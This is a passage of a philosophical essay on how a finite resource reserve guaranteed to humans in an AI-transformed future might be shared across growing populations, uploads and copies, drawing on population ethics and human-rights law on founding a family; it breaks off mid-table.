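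The total view therefore favours a small reserve, or none, but once a treaty has set aside resources that only humans may use, it favours filling the reserve with people. Person-affecting views instead favour a generous reserve for those who exist and give no particular reason to fill it.

Person-affecting views protect humans only until digital minds exist, because those minds are then existing individuals whose interests also count. Fast thinking matters especially at that point, because extra hardware can give an existing mind thousands more years of experience within one calendar year.

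There might even be a duty to create such minds. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, finds that a utilitarian could accept such a duty and that a Kantian probably would not. Conklin argues that the environmental harm of making the hardware and the exhaustion of the rare metals it needs would outweigh any such duty. Because this argument is about scarce materials, it would be much weaker if industry could use resources from space. It also resembles the argument for having fewer human children because of climate change.

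### A crowded reserve and the non-identity problem

Suppose a reserve can give 20 billion people a decent minimum, and humanity must choose between two policies. Under Restraint, the population in 300 years is 10 billion, and each person has twice the minimum. Under Growth, it is 40 billion, and each person has half the minimum. Life under Growth is hard but still worth living.

It is difficult to say which of the 40 billion Growth has made worse off, though it seems to wrong them. A person's identity depends on the egg and sperm they grew from, and a small change in the timing of conception would almost certainly have produced someone else. Population policy changes when people have children and whom they meet. Even far smaller interventions have such effects. The European Commission has estimated that its student exchange programme, Erasmus, may have led to more than a million births. Each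 of the 40 billion has a life worth living, and after 300 years practically none of them would have existed under Restraint.

Parfit illustrated the non-identity problem with a community that uses up its natural resources, living slightly better for two centuries and leaving later people much worse off. He took the problem as a reason to judge outcomes by something other than their effects on particular people, and many philosophers responded by adopting the total view.

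That response does not help here, because the two policies also produce different numbers of people. If life is only just worth living at a tenth of the minimum, and well-being is measured by the logarithm as before, each person has 1.6 units under Growth and 3.0 under Restraint. The totals are about 64 billion units for Growth and 30 billion for Restraint, so the crowded reserve is better on the total view. Parfit's depletion case is easier for the total view, because if the number of people stays the same, a lower quality of life means a lower total.

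A few philosophers accept that Growth wrongs nobody. David Boonin suggests that it seems wrong only because poor lives are usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, which is not true in these unusual cases. But many people who fully understand the cases still think the choice is wrong.

Another option is to define harm differently. On the threshold conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intergenerational justice defends, an act can harm people by bringing them into existence below a level they are owed, even if they could not have existed at a higher one. By this test, Growth harms all 40 billion people. The test suits a guaranteed share because the guarantee already sets a level. However, it permits growth up to 20 billion people, even though each would then have only half as much as under Restraint.

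Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive would waive a right that would have prevented their existence. The reply is that being glad of the result does not cancel a wrong. In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell a man a seat on a plane because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves his life, but it is still unjust.

A harder objection is that the right may lead us to blame the wrong people. Once the reserve holds 40 billion, every new child falls below the minimum, including the only child of a couple who did nothing to cause the crowding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on nonidentity discusses a similar case, in which an enslaved couple have a child who is certain to be born a slave. It seems implausible that the parents act wrongly. The blame belongs to those who keep them enslaved, and in the crowded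 reserve it would belong mainly to the earlier people who chose Growth when they could have chosen Restraint.

Roberts has also tried to answer the problem with probabilities. Before anyone chooses, each possible person has a tiny chance of being born under either policy. If those chances are equal, the policy that would give someone a better life has the higher expected value for them. But a policy that produces four times as many people gives a possible person roughly four times the chance of being born. In the example, that more than makes up for the poorer life, so Growth has the higher expected value. To favour Restraint, the calculation would have to leave out what people lose by never existing, as Roberts does in defending the asymmetry.

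The problem does not rule out every complaint. A child already conceived when the neighbours have their sixth baby will exist whatever the neighbours do, and can complain if its portion shrinks. If people lived very long lives, they could make such complaints centuries later. Someone alive when humanity chose Growth and still alive 300 years later could compare the crowded reserve with what they would have had under Restraint.

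### Whether a people must grow in order to continue

A different response treats humanity as a whole as the victim. Page argues in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change* that harm-based theories of justice fit badly with policies that determine which individuals will exist. A group can exist under either policy, just as a nation can survive a complete change of membership. Humanity could then complain that Growth had left it poorer than it would have been, even if no individual could make that complaint.

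The complaint needs an account of what is good for a group. Growth has harmed humanity if a group does well when its members do well on average, but has benefited it if a group does well by being large. It is also hard to explain why harm to a group should matter if none of its members is worse off. The phrase "the people of the 24th century" refers to different people under each policy. Those who live under Growth are poorer, but Parfit doubted that any familiar moral principle makes that difference a wrong.

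A group that survives the replacement of all its members also needs something to make it the same group. Barnett observes that ordinary generations already replace one another completely, and sees a preference for human successors over AI successors as loyalty to a species. Others answer that they want to preserve human values or ways of life, and would welcome emulated humans, minds copied from human brains onto computers. Bostrom and Shulman think such an emulation could be conscious, and that the original person could survive as an emulation. If emulations and their copies were members of humanity, the group could grow as fast as someone could supply the hardware, and limiting human births would no longer limit its claims.

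A biological people needs births to continue, which may give its members some reason to have children. Meyer, in *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*, allows that people now alive may have some obligation to procreate out of regard for others who exist or will exist. The old need younger people to care for them, for example, and many projects are worth starting only if someone will carry them on. These interests support having successors, but not having more of them in every generation. A population of constant size can continue indefinitely, and so can a shrinking one if it stops shrinking in time.

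Growth can still sometimes help a people survive as a group. A people of a few hundred could die out through one epidemic or lose its language within two generations, and a people reduced by persecution may need to recover. Both reasons for growth end once the group is large enough to be secure. A wish to keep up with rival groups has no such limit. If every people grows at the same rate to protect its standing, none gains on the others, and each person's part of a fixed reserve gets smaller.

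## A fixed total or a share for every person

If people born after an agreement have a claim once they exist, someone has to give up resources whenever a child is born. The rule that sets the size of the human reserve determines who gives them up.

### Who pays for one more birth

With a fixed total, each new person's share comes out of everyone else's. In a population of eight billion, one birth costs each person, parents included, about an eight-billionth of their income. A couple considering a fourth child therefore has almost no financial reason to stop at three, even if the same choice by many couples would make them all poorer.

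Under per-capita indexing, the resources for each additional person come from whoever holds the rest, such as digital minds or the owners of AI systems. Humans lose nothing by having more children as long as these other holders have enough left to transfer. But the other holders would gain from keeping human birth rates low, and they may well be the more powerful side.

Another method is to count people only once. Each group receives a portion proportional to its population in a chosen base year, and keeps that portion however its population changes. An additional child then reduces what the other members of its own group receive, but not what other groups receive. If the group is a nation, its government has reason to discourage growth, but parents still pass most of the loss on to their compatriots. Parents bear more of the loss in smaller groups. If the group is a single family, the parents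 and their other children bear all of it, much as under an endowment requirement.

Under staged release, officials distribute part of the reserve based on an early population count and hold the rest for later counts. People alive at the start give up any permanent right to the part held back, so that it can provide for people born later. Each group also has a reason to be as large as possible at each new count.

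Two communities of a million people each, like those in the earlier example, show how much the choice matters. One keeps its numbers steady and the other doubles every generation, and the reserve yields four million minimum incomes a year. Suppose that under per-capita indexing, outsiders guarantee each person two minimum incomes, and that under staged release, officials permanently assign half the reserve according to the opening head count and the other half according to a count two generations later. Until that second count, everyone alive shares the income from the second half equally. The table gives income per person in multiples of the minimum, with the steady community first.

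| Design | Start | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 2 / 2 | 1.33 / 1.33 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Per-capita indexing | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Base-year head count | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0.50 | 2 / 0.25 |
| Release in stages | 2 / 2 | 1.67 / 1.17 | 1.40 / 0.65 | 1.40 / 0.33 |

Indexing keeps everyone comfortable only because outsiders contribute more each time the human total rises. That total grows from 4 million minimum incomes to 10 million after two generations and 18 million after three. The other designs divide only the original 4 million.

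Under a fixed total, the growing community's share of the reserve rises from a half to eight ninths in three generations, although each of its members gets poorer. Leaders who care about their community's influence might welcome the larger share. A base year removes this reward for growth, but it leaves each grandchild in the growing community with a quarter of what each grandchild in the neighbouring community has.

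### A quadrillionth for everybody

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels. Two of them, a fantastically good life and a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, are per-person guarantees for "everybody". They consider the case for each level plausible, but weaker for more demanding levels.

They do not specify whether "everybody" includes people not yet born. If it means only the 8.3 billion people now alive, their quadrillionths add up to less than a hundred-thousandth of the universe, and the promise costs the digital minds almost nothing. If it means every later human as well, the promise uses up the universe when the population reaches 10^15. At 1 per cent growth, the formula used earlier for how long a reserve lasts gives

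ln(10^15 / 8.3 × 10^9) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,180 years

Human claims would exceed the 0.01 per cent in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C after about 250 years, and the 10 per cent for incumbent humanity after about 940. By year 1,180, humans would be entitled to everything, but settlers travelling at the speed of light could have reached only the stars within 1,180 light-years. The guarantee would therefore fail in practice long before human claims reached the total.

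A quadrillionth is also far more than anybody needs. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann quote an estimate by the investor Jaan Tallinn that a single galaxy, out of a hundred billion, would provide 50 star systems for every human alive. At that rate, a quadrillionth of all the galaxies is nearly 40 million star systems. If a fantastically good life took only one star, a guarantee of such a life could last about 2,900 years at 1 per cent population growth, instead of 1,180. As with the fixed shares discussed earlier, a vast change in the amount per person makes only a modest difference to when the guarantee runs out.

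Over a few decades, it may hardly matter whether the guarantee is a fixed total or a share for every person. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government pays a "citizen's dividend" that rises with the production of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it grows from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. With payments rising that fast, people would hardly notice whether a birth raised government spending or reduced everyone's payment.

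A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, quoted by a reader under the announcement, says that average wealth can rise about 200-fold during the 2030s partly because the human population isn't increasing much. Population growth of 1 per cent a year would take about 420 years to cancel out even the 64-fold rise in the dividend. That is a long time to voters, but a treaty meant to be permanent has to cover it.

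### Earlier disputes about equal shares of the Earth

Philosophers and economists have debated the same choice for land and minerals. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that nobody made the Earth's natural resources, so everyone has an equal claim to their value. Owners would pay that value into a global fund, and every person would receive an equal payment from it. The whole world would share a fixed total. A growing population would bid up rents, so the fund might take in more money, but the same land would have to serve more people.

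In *Natural Resources*, Armstrong argues against aiming for equal shares of nature. Equal shares would transfer money from Nigeria, which is rich in resources but poor overall, to Switzerland, which has few resources but is wealthy. They would also give a seriously ill person no more than a healthy one. Armstrong would first secure what each person needs for basic rights, then spend the proceeds of resource taxes on reducing overall inequality. For a human reserve, this suggests guaranteeing everyone that minimum before dividing any surplus equally per person.

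Armstrong also objects that Steiner lets people keep whatever they produce by their own labour, so those with marketable talents end up richer. This objection would be much weaker in a world run by AI, where talent would make little difference because human labour would earn almost nothing. Gifts between the living, which Steiner also allows, would matter more. Steiner tries to block inheritance at death, but that works only if the fund pays each newcomer, because if the reserve were divided only once, a ban on inheritance would leave most later generations with nothing.

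In *Each Child's Rights*, the American economist Nicolaus Tideman argues that equal rights to the Earth change how a birth affects other people. Where people have a right only to what they earn, an additional worker may lower wages, but employers gain what the other workers lose. Where everyone has an equal right to land and minerals, each additional child leaves less for everyone born earlier. A larger population also makes some goods cheaper to produce, which helps offset this loss. When the savings no longer cover the whole loss, so that each birth lowers everyone else's real income, Tideman calls the situation a scarcity of parenting opportunities.

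If all nations grow at the same rate, each can decide how to divide the cost between parents and everyone else. If one nation grows faster, Tideman holds that its children have the same claim as any other children, but that the nation owes compensation to slower-growing nations, because they must set aside more resources to keep their own children's opportunities as good as before.

After one generation, equal division gives all three million people 1.33 minimum incomes each, so each member of the steady community has lost 0.67. If the growing community fully repays that loss, the steady community's members are back at 2 and the growing community's members have 1 each, the same incomes as under a base-year head count. Tideman's scheme treats the children better than a base-year head count only if their parents' generation pays the debt out of its own portion, because the children bear any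 payment that their nation postpones.

Steven Luper-Foy, a philosopher at Trinity University in Texas, applies equal shares between generations. In the scheme proposed by Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, a generation that expects the next one to be the same size sets aside half of the world's natural resources for it. If the next generation will be twice as large, it sets aside two thirds, and if three times as large, three quarters. In general, a generation whose successor is *g* times its own size keeps

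1 / (1 + *g*)

of what it has. People who decide to have more children thus have less to use themselves. An expanded World Bank would lease out land and sell temporary rights to extract minerals, and would share out the profits. Luper-Foy would not pay every adult the same, because people with many children would then be passing part of the cost on to the childless. Those with fewer children would receive more.

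The rule works for one generation but fails over many. Even if the population never grows, each generation keeps half of what it receives, so the tenth keeps about a thousandth of the original stock. Luper-Foy recognises this and adds the condition that a generation may have children, consume and pollute only at rates every later generation could match. Growth at any steady percentage fails that condition if the reserve is finite. In 1992, with nearly 5.5 billion people alive, Luper-Foy thought the next generation should be much smaller.

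### Whether a base year makes children pay for their parents' choices

Climate negotiators discussing equal rights to emit carbon dioxide had to consider base years for population. Under Contraction and Convergence, a plan that the Global Commons Institute in London put forward in the 1990s, governments would agree on a shrinking worldwide total of emissions, and national allowances would move towards an equal amount per person by a set date. Allowances based on current population would reward population growth, so the plan let negotiators choose a base year after which growth would not increase a country's allowance.

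A base year favours countries whose populations have already stopped growing. A young population keeps growing for decades after couples start having only two children each, because so many of its members have yet to become parents. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 2002 basing allowances on a forecast of each country's population at a future date. A country would then lose only if it grew faster than expected, and would gain if it grew more slowly. A forecast would suit a human reserve for a few decades, but forecasts are unreliable over centuries, and each country would push for a high estimate of its own future population.

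A more basic objection is that a base year penalizes children for their parents' choices. Tideman thinks it would be unjust to tell the children of a fast-growing nation that they must manage with less because their parents had too many of them. Equal rights belong to individuals, who do not lose them by having many siblings or compatriots.

Defenders of a base year can reply that children lose under a fixed total too. In the example, after two generations, a child in the steady community receives 0.8 of the minimum under equal division, instead of twice the minimum. That child did not choose the growth either, and neither did its parents or its government. If some children must lose, the loss should arguably fall in the community that could have prevented it.

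This reply works better for communities than for individual children. An only child in the growing community receives half the minimum because other parents there had many children. Dividing resources by family instead of by nation would spare that child, but the loss would then fall mostly on children with many siblings, who are no more responsible for the growth.

Combining a base year with a safety net partly meets the objection. After two generations, the steady community could give up everything above the minimum and raise the growing community's members from 0.5 to 0.75. But a growing community that expects such help has less reason to slow its growth, and after another doubling, giving up the same amount would raise its members only to 0.375. Unless growth stops, help for the children therefore has to come with some way of charging the adults, as Tideman and Luper-Foy both saw.

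### Dividing space once or in rounds

Most of the resources a future reserve might contain are in space, where nobody yet has a recognised claim. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed giving everyone alive on a single day an equal, transferable share of them. The distribution would happen only once, and people would provide for their descendants from what they had. Peterson and colleagues revive this proposal, which they call Inheritance Day, to give people capital when their skills no longer earn an income. They prefer it to continual redistribution partly because continual redistribution appears to reward high birth rates and so provokes opposition.

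Inheritance Day works like a base-year head count in which every person is a separate group. The shares could still be large after being divided many times. If each share were a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, as a reader of *AI 2040* estimated, and every couple divided their two shares equally among four children, each descendant's share would take 17 generations to fall below a quadrillionth.

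Parents might sell their claims instead of passing them on. The same reader doubted that many would, since there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Peterson and colleagues worry more about early mistakes by people who have never managed capital, so they would release most of each share gradually from a trust. The trust would indirectly protect an owner's children, but it would not give them shares of their own. Luper-Foy's objection to "first come, first served", that it can leave future generations with no resources, therefore also applies to a single distribution.

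The choice of date also matters. According to Lewis (2009), Drexler suggested 12 April 2011. Lewis liked the plan but thought that date was far too soon for any agreement. It was 25 years after Drexler's book, which gave couples enough notice to raise a large family and collect a share for every child. A date in the past would remove that incentive, but it would exclude children born since then.

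The *AI 2040* supplement on space governance suggests rounds of 10 per cent each, the first at once, the next after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. If each round went to the people alive at the time, each person's portion would shrink as the population grew. At 1 per cent annual growth, the population would be 2.7 times its original size after a century and about 21,000 times after a millennium. Each person in the third round would receive about 1/21,000 of what each person received in the first.

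Another suggestion is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for a later round. If stars were evenly spread, the second round would include seven times as many stars as the first, and the third 19 times as many. If rounds were a thousand years apart and the population grew at 0.1 per cent a year, each person in the second round would receive about 2.6 times as much as each person in the first. At 1 per cent growth, each would receive about a three-thousandth as much. Larger later rounds can therefore make up for slow population growth, at least for a while, but not for fast growth.

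Somebody would also have to guard the resources held back. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the same supplement, that every probe sent to another star should carry a superintelligent AI to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. The guard must be present because news of a conquest could take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. Forethought leaves open how people should allocate the resources. But the same delay means that head counts shared between galaxies would arrive millions of years out of date, so only a division fixed in advance could work at that scale.

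### Whether uploads and copies should count

If shares depend on a later head count, people have a reason to multiply before it, and some might do so by copying themselves. Copies of an upload, or emulated human, need no childhood. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber today's human population after 33 days. If each copy could claim a quadrillionth of the universe, nothing would be left after 50 days.

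A genetic clone starts life as a baby, grows up with its own experiences and is in effect an identical twin born late. No country counts identical twins as one person, so a proposal to treat all of a person's clones as a single claimant is hard to defend for genetic clones. It makes more sense for copies of an upload, which begin with all of the original's memories.

Excluding uploads from the count would be the simplest way to prevent abuse. But if Bostrom and Shulman are right that a person can survive as an emulation, it would take away a dying woman's claim because she uploaded herself to stay alive. It would also conflict with their most modest minimum, which includes the option of "posthuman" ways of living.

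Counting every copy in full is also hard to defend, though Bostrom and Shulman's principles seem at first to require it. They hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a being's material and origin don't affect its moral status, so each copy would have interests of its own. But they add that beings with equal moral status may still need different laws. For example, society might limit the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, to remove the motive for making them. It could limit such copies' claims on the reserve for the same reason.

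Under a third rule, a person would keep their claim after uploading but would have to divide it with any copies. An upload entitled to a ten-billionth of the universe who made one copy would keep half of that share and give the copy the other half. This applies the idea of a base-year head count to a single person. The objection that children had no part in their parents' decision is much weaker here, because a copy remembers deciding to make a copy and knowing that it would have to share.

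The rule needs an exception for anyone copied without consent, since a thief should not be able to halve the victim's claim. Each copy would have a definite portion from the day of copying, so nobody would need to decide when the two became separate people, even though after a century apart they may have such different friends, beliefs and plans that it would be odd to call them one person.

Splitting a person's claim among their copies protects other people's portions, but it doesn't protect the copies. If someone began with a ten-billionth of the universe and the number of copies doubled every day, each copy would have less than a quadrillionth after 17 days. If the copying continued, each would eventually have too little to run on, and each could suffer as much as the original.

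## What the right to found a family protects

However humans divide the reserve, the people whose resources support additional children may want to limit births. Human rights law gives adults a right to found a family. Whether that right rules out such limits depends on what it protects, and the legal texts leave much of this open.

### The texts from 1948 to 1994

Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives men and women of full age the right "to marry and to found a family" (United Nations, *The International Bill of Human Rights*, 2026). It does not mention a number of children. Utrecht University's *Article 16* explains that marriage comes first in the wording because most people at the time thought it should come before founding a family.

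Two binding treaties repeat the right. Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) makes it subject to the national laws that govern its exercise, which leaves governments some discretion. Article 23 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) has no such clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, wrote in *CCPR General comment No. 19* (1990) that founding a family implies "in principle" the possibility to procreate, and that family planning policies should not be "discriminatory or compulsory". A campaign group, the Fair Start Movement (2021), takes "in principle" to leave room for competing interests. That may be right, but the Committee still tells governments in its next sentence not to pursue those interests by compulsion.

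Eighty-four states met in Tehran in 1968. Their declaration, the United Nations' *Proclamation of the Teheran, 1968* (1968), gives parents a basic right "to determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children". According to UNFPA, the UN's population agency, it was the first global agreement to affirm this right.

Many who promoted the wording wanted fewer births. Geschichte Menschenrechte's *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)* describes how John D. Rockefeller III recruited 30 heads of state, representing 39 per cent of the world's people, to sign a statement in 1967. The statement called unplanned population growth a threat to the world, and the choice of how many children to have a basic human right. As long as people with access to contraception could be expected to choose small families, nobody had to decide what should happen if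 they freely chose to have six children. Garrett Hardin raised that possibility in 1968 and attacked the Universal Declaration because of it.

Later texts extended the right to more people and added access to the means of exercising it. Article 16 of the UN convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW, 1979) gives women the same right as men to decide on the number and spacing of their children, with access to the information, education and means to do so. The programme that governments agreed on in Cairo in 1994 extends the right from parents to "all couples and individuals". It also asks them to consider their living and future children and their responsibilities towards the community.

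This is the closest the texts come to defining "responsibly", and it is a request to parents that gives governments no power over them. MUVS's *The human right to family planning* notes that none of these instruments includes compulsion. But the Tehran and Cairo documents are not treaties, and none of the texts covers the case where people's free choices about having children together exhaust the resources everyone depends on.

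### Two cases about who may have children

Courts have mostly considered the right when a government singled somebody out. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a state law that allowed sterilization after three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". The man facing sterilization had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, so a stranger who repeatedly stole money from a till could be sterilized, but a clerk who repeatedly took the same amount could not.

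The justices struck the law down because it treated similar crimes unequally. Their opinion called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and warned that states could use sterilization to make groups the majority disliked "wither and disappear". (The Genocide Convention of 1948 later banned measures to prevent births within a group when the aim is to destroy it.) But the justices declined to say how far a state's power over reproduction extends. Chief Justice Stone accepted that a state could sterilize someone after a proper inquiry into whether harmful tendencies were hereditary. A limit that applied equally to everyone would therefore avoid the fault that decided *Skinner*, though it might have others.

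The European Court of Human Rights case *Dickson v. the United Kingdom* (2007) concerned the government's refusal to help a prisoner and his wife conceive by artificial insemination. Kirk Dickson was serving a life sentence for murder, and his wife Lorraine would be 51 at his earliest release. The government granted such requests only in exceptional circumstances, and it refused this one partly because it doubted that the child would have enough money or family support.

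By 12 votes to 5, the judges found a breach of article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. They saw no need to examine article 12. They held that the choice to become a genetic parent was so important that governments normally have little discretion over it, and that the British policy was too strict to allow anyone to weigh the couple's interests properly. Officials could consider the welfare of a future child, but that could not justify stopping these parents from trying to conceive. Although Lorraine already had three children from earlier relationships, the judges called the matter vitally important to both applicants. This suggests that the interest in having a child does not end with the first, although Kirk had no children.

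The judgment would give only limited help to someone challenging a population cap. The couple would have paid for the insemination themselves, and the judges noted that it would place no significant financial demand on the state. They also accepted that governments have more discretion over complex "choices of social strategy" on which European countries disagree. A cap without exceptions would probably fail for the same reason as the prison policy. A cap might survive if a parliament had debated it, it allowed exceptions and it protected a reserve close to exhaustion.

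### Freedom, means and resources

A right to found a family could protect only freedom from interference, so that nobody may force a person to have or not to have children. It could also include access to means such as contraception or fertility treatment. It could go further and include a claim to resources for raising each child.

The American law professor John Robertson (2008) mainly defends freedom from interference. In *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom*, he describes procreative liberty as a presumptive right against the state. The burden is on the state to justify stopping people from having children, and only weighty interests can justify it. He observes that American conservatives and liberals both condemn forced contraception and forced abortion, even in overpopulated societies.

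The texts give firmer support for access to the means of preventing births than for access to the means of having children. CEDAW obliges governments to provide access to family planning, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 22* (2016) treats reproductive health as part of the right to health. It is much less settled whether that includes paying for in vitro fertilization (IVF). It can also be hard to distinguish a claim to freedom from a claim to means. The Dicksons needed the prison only to let somebody collect a sample, and the judges did not decide whether the couple were asking the state to help or not to interfere.

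The claim to resources is the most demanding part of the right and has the least support as a right of parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) reports that some philosophers derive from the right to procreate a claim to enough environmental resources to raise children justly. The claim of a child already born is easier to defend, and article 25 of the Universal Declaration supports it by giving everyone a right to an adequate standard of living.

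A lack of resources keeps many people from having as many children as they want. For its 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis*, UNFPA worked with the polling company YouGov to survey more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Of these, 39 per cent said that money had limited, or would limit, how many children they had, while only 12 per cent named infertility. Among respondents over 50, 31 per cent had fewer children than they wanted. Many people also lack the means to avoid births, as about a third of all respondents had experienced an unintended pregnancy.

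A government can thus fully respect freedom from interference while many people still cannot have the families they want. The obstacle they name most often is money. A generous human reserve would remove it, and births might rise. The survey doesn't show by how much, because the reasons people give for having few children are not always the actual causes. Only 19 per cent named money in Sweden, compared with 58 per cent in South Korea, yet fertility is well below replacement in both countries.

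### How many children each ground supports

Control over one's own body is the strongest ground for resisting force, and it applies however many children a woman has. Forcing her to abort a fifth pregnancy is as much an assault as forcing her to abort her first. But this ground protects only against physical interference, so it doesn't rule out a tax on the fifth child or a refusal to enlarge the reserve.

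The philosopher Jake Earl thinks people have no procreative rights beyond protections of this kind. *Against Procreative Moral Rights* (Earl 2021) imagines a woman called Jada who cannot carry a pregnancy and wants doctors to create an embryo from her egg and place it in a surrogate. The law forbids this because it uses scarce medical resources and delays the adoption of orphans. Nobody interferes with Jada's body or her home, and she may still become a parent by adopting or through a surrogate who provides the egg. Earl concludes that the law may be bad policy but violates none of her rights. Having a genetic child may matter enormously to her, but visiting Machu Picchu also matters enormously to some people, and the authorities may still limit tourism there.

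The comparison with tourism is the weakest step in Earl's argument. Most people regard having a child as far more central to a life than any journey, as did the judges in *Dickson*. Earl also assumes for the sake of argument that people have a right to become parents, and concedes that his objection is a problem for anyone who bases that right on how much parenthood matters. If the importance of parenthood can justify a right to raise a child, he needs a further reason why it cannot justify a right to create one.

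Few people are in Jada's position today, but nearly everybody would be if artificial wombs became the usual way to have children. An authority could then limit births by controlling the machines, and bodily integrity would no longer protect family size.

The interest in being a parent supports a right to have at least one child, if people have a strong interest in raising a child of their own and not only in caring for children generally. Adoption might satisfy this interest without a birth, though there are too few children available for everyone to adopt. People can experience parenthood without having a second child, although a second child adds to that experience.

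The case for a second child is stronger when based on the children's interests than on the parents'. In *Overpopulation and the Right to Childbearing*, a reader of the philosopher Sarah Conly (2015) pointed out that if everyone had one child, the next generations would have no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins. Once their parents died, people without a partner or child would have no close family. Conly accepted that something valuable would be lost, but replied that nobody has a right to particular relatives and that people also form close ties outside the family.

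If respecting people's choices means letting them control their own lives, it applies to a couple who want seven children as much as to a couple who want none. Harm to others limits that control, so the number of children a couple may have depends on circumstances. Seven might be harmless in an almost empty reserve, but even two might be too many in a full one.

Religious conviction is similar. A couple may believe they must accept every child God sends, and freedom of religion protects many demanding beliefs, but Conly notes that it would not protect human sacrifice. The wish to keep a community going is different because it does imply a number of children, though for the whole community rather than each couple. If a third of women have no children, the others need an average of 3.15 each to reach the replacement level. If a fifth of the children grow up and leave, women need to average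 about 2.6 for the community to keep its size, and those who leave still draw on the reserve. A community can therefore stay the same size while adding to the total human population.

### Conditions on having children

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 1979 essay, "Begetting, Bearing, and Rearing", that people have a right to create children only if they have a feasible plan for raising them. They need not raise the children themselves if someone else is willing to. The condition is attractive because having a child involves making sure it is raised, so someone who plans to abandon a baby cannot claim to be founding a family.

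O'Neill's condition sets no maximum number of children. It allows a couple to have as many as they can care for, which may be eight or none. With a guaranteed reserve, the condition might exclude hardly anyone on financial grounds, because every parent could cite the guarantee. The plan would still need adults with time and affection to give, unless machines supplied those as well. It would also be hard to say whether people legally obliged to fund the reserve count as willing.

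The condition also does not settle what happens when plans are feasible separately but not together. If a reserve has room for a hundred more people and a thousand couples each plan one child, each plan is feasible on its own, but the reserve cannot support all of them.

In *One child*, Conly (2016) does set a maximum, arguing that neither of the two most common accounts of rights supports a second child when overpopulation threatens serious harm. On the first account, people have a right to what they need for a decent life. Conly compares children with food, where a right to nourishment is not a right to lobster and champagne. Even if people need the experience of raising a child, one is enough. She doubts that they need it at all, but she thinks equality gives everyone a claim to one child, since humanity should continue and there is no reason to reserve childbearing for one group.

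On the second account, rights protect people's choices. Conly answers that nobody has a right to choose what would be devastating for others, just as free speech does not cover falsely shouting "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. The limit she defends is one child for every two parents. She first preferred a limit of two children, partly because a limit of one would make it harder for single and gay people to find someone to have a child with. She changed her mind because young populations keep growing for decades at two children per couple, and because she thought the Earth could not sustain even its existing population.

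Conly's argument depends heavily on how much danger population growth poses. She relied on a UN projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100, a billion more than the UN now expects. Erik Magnusson (2016), reviewing *One child*, accepts her general thesis but finds the limit of one child arbitrary. He points out that the harm a new person does depends on how much they consume, so one child per couple may be too strict a limit in a poor country and too generous in a rich one. Conly doubts that people will consume less voluntarily. Magnusson answers that it is equally naive to expect them to have fewer children voluntarily, and that if coercion is necessary, governments should restrict frivolous consumption first.

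If a human reserve guaranteed everyone the same minimum, each additional child would claim the same amount, and Magnusson's complaint about rich and poor countries would lose much of its force. His other complaint would still apply if some people lived far above the minimum, because they could give up luxuries before anyone had to forgo having a child.

Another objection to a limit is that one more child among billions harms nobody noticeably. Conly compares having that child to throwing a lit match at a house soaked in petrol, where the thrower is responsible even though others poured the petrol. But one birth cannot exhaust a reserve for billions the way one match can burn down a house. Having a child is more like taking an extra cup of water from a shared tank. Each person's extra cup is harmless, and the case for a limit rests on fairness to those who hold back.

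Even if Conly is right that nobody has a right to a second child when the reserve is nearly full, it does not follow that anyone may use force to prevent one. Conly illustrates this with a trespasser who crosses a distant corner of her field. He has no right to be there, but she may not shoot him, even if that is the only way to stop him, because he has a right not to be shot. Similarly, a woman might have no right to a second child and still have a right not to be sterilized or have her pregnancy ended against her will.

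Conly therefore proposes education, free access to contraception, tax incentives and fines that rise with income. She accepts that some people would pay the fine and have the child, as some people steal despite the penalties. A reserve could support a few such families, but not if their descendants also exceeded the limit for centuries.

Fines also involve some force. Someone who refuses to pay may lose property or go to prison, and that threat can push a pregnant woman towards an abortion she does not want. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, sees continuity between forced sterilization and policies that offered poor women medical aid if they accepted a contraceptive implant. If a woman cannot manage without the aid, her consent means little. The same would be true if people had no wages to live on and a reserve stopped supporting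 mothers after their first child.

### What the right would cost a finite reserve

Freedom from force does not by itself draw on the reserve, since it obliges others only to leave people alone. It draws heavily on the reserve only when every child also has a claim to a decent minimum.

Providing access to contraception and fertility treatment requires limited resources per adult. Contraception lowers later demands on the reserve by preventing unwanted births, while fertility treatment raises those demands.

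The amount of resources needed to meet a claim for each child depends on how many children the claim covers. The table assumes that every adult belongs to a couple, every couple has the full number of children covered, all children reach adulthood and a generation lasts 30 years. It starts with today's 8.3 billion people and, for simplicity, ignores the overlap between generations.

| Children covered per couple | With ordinary lifespans | If nobody died |
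|---|---|---|
| One | The population halves each generation | It levels off at 16.6 billion |
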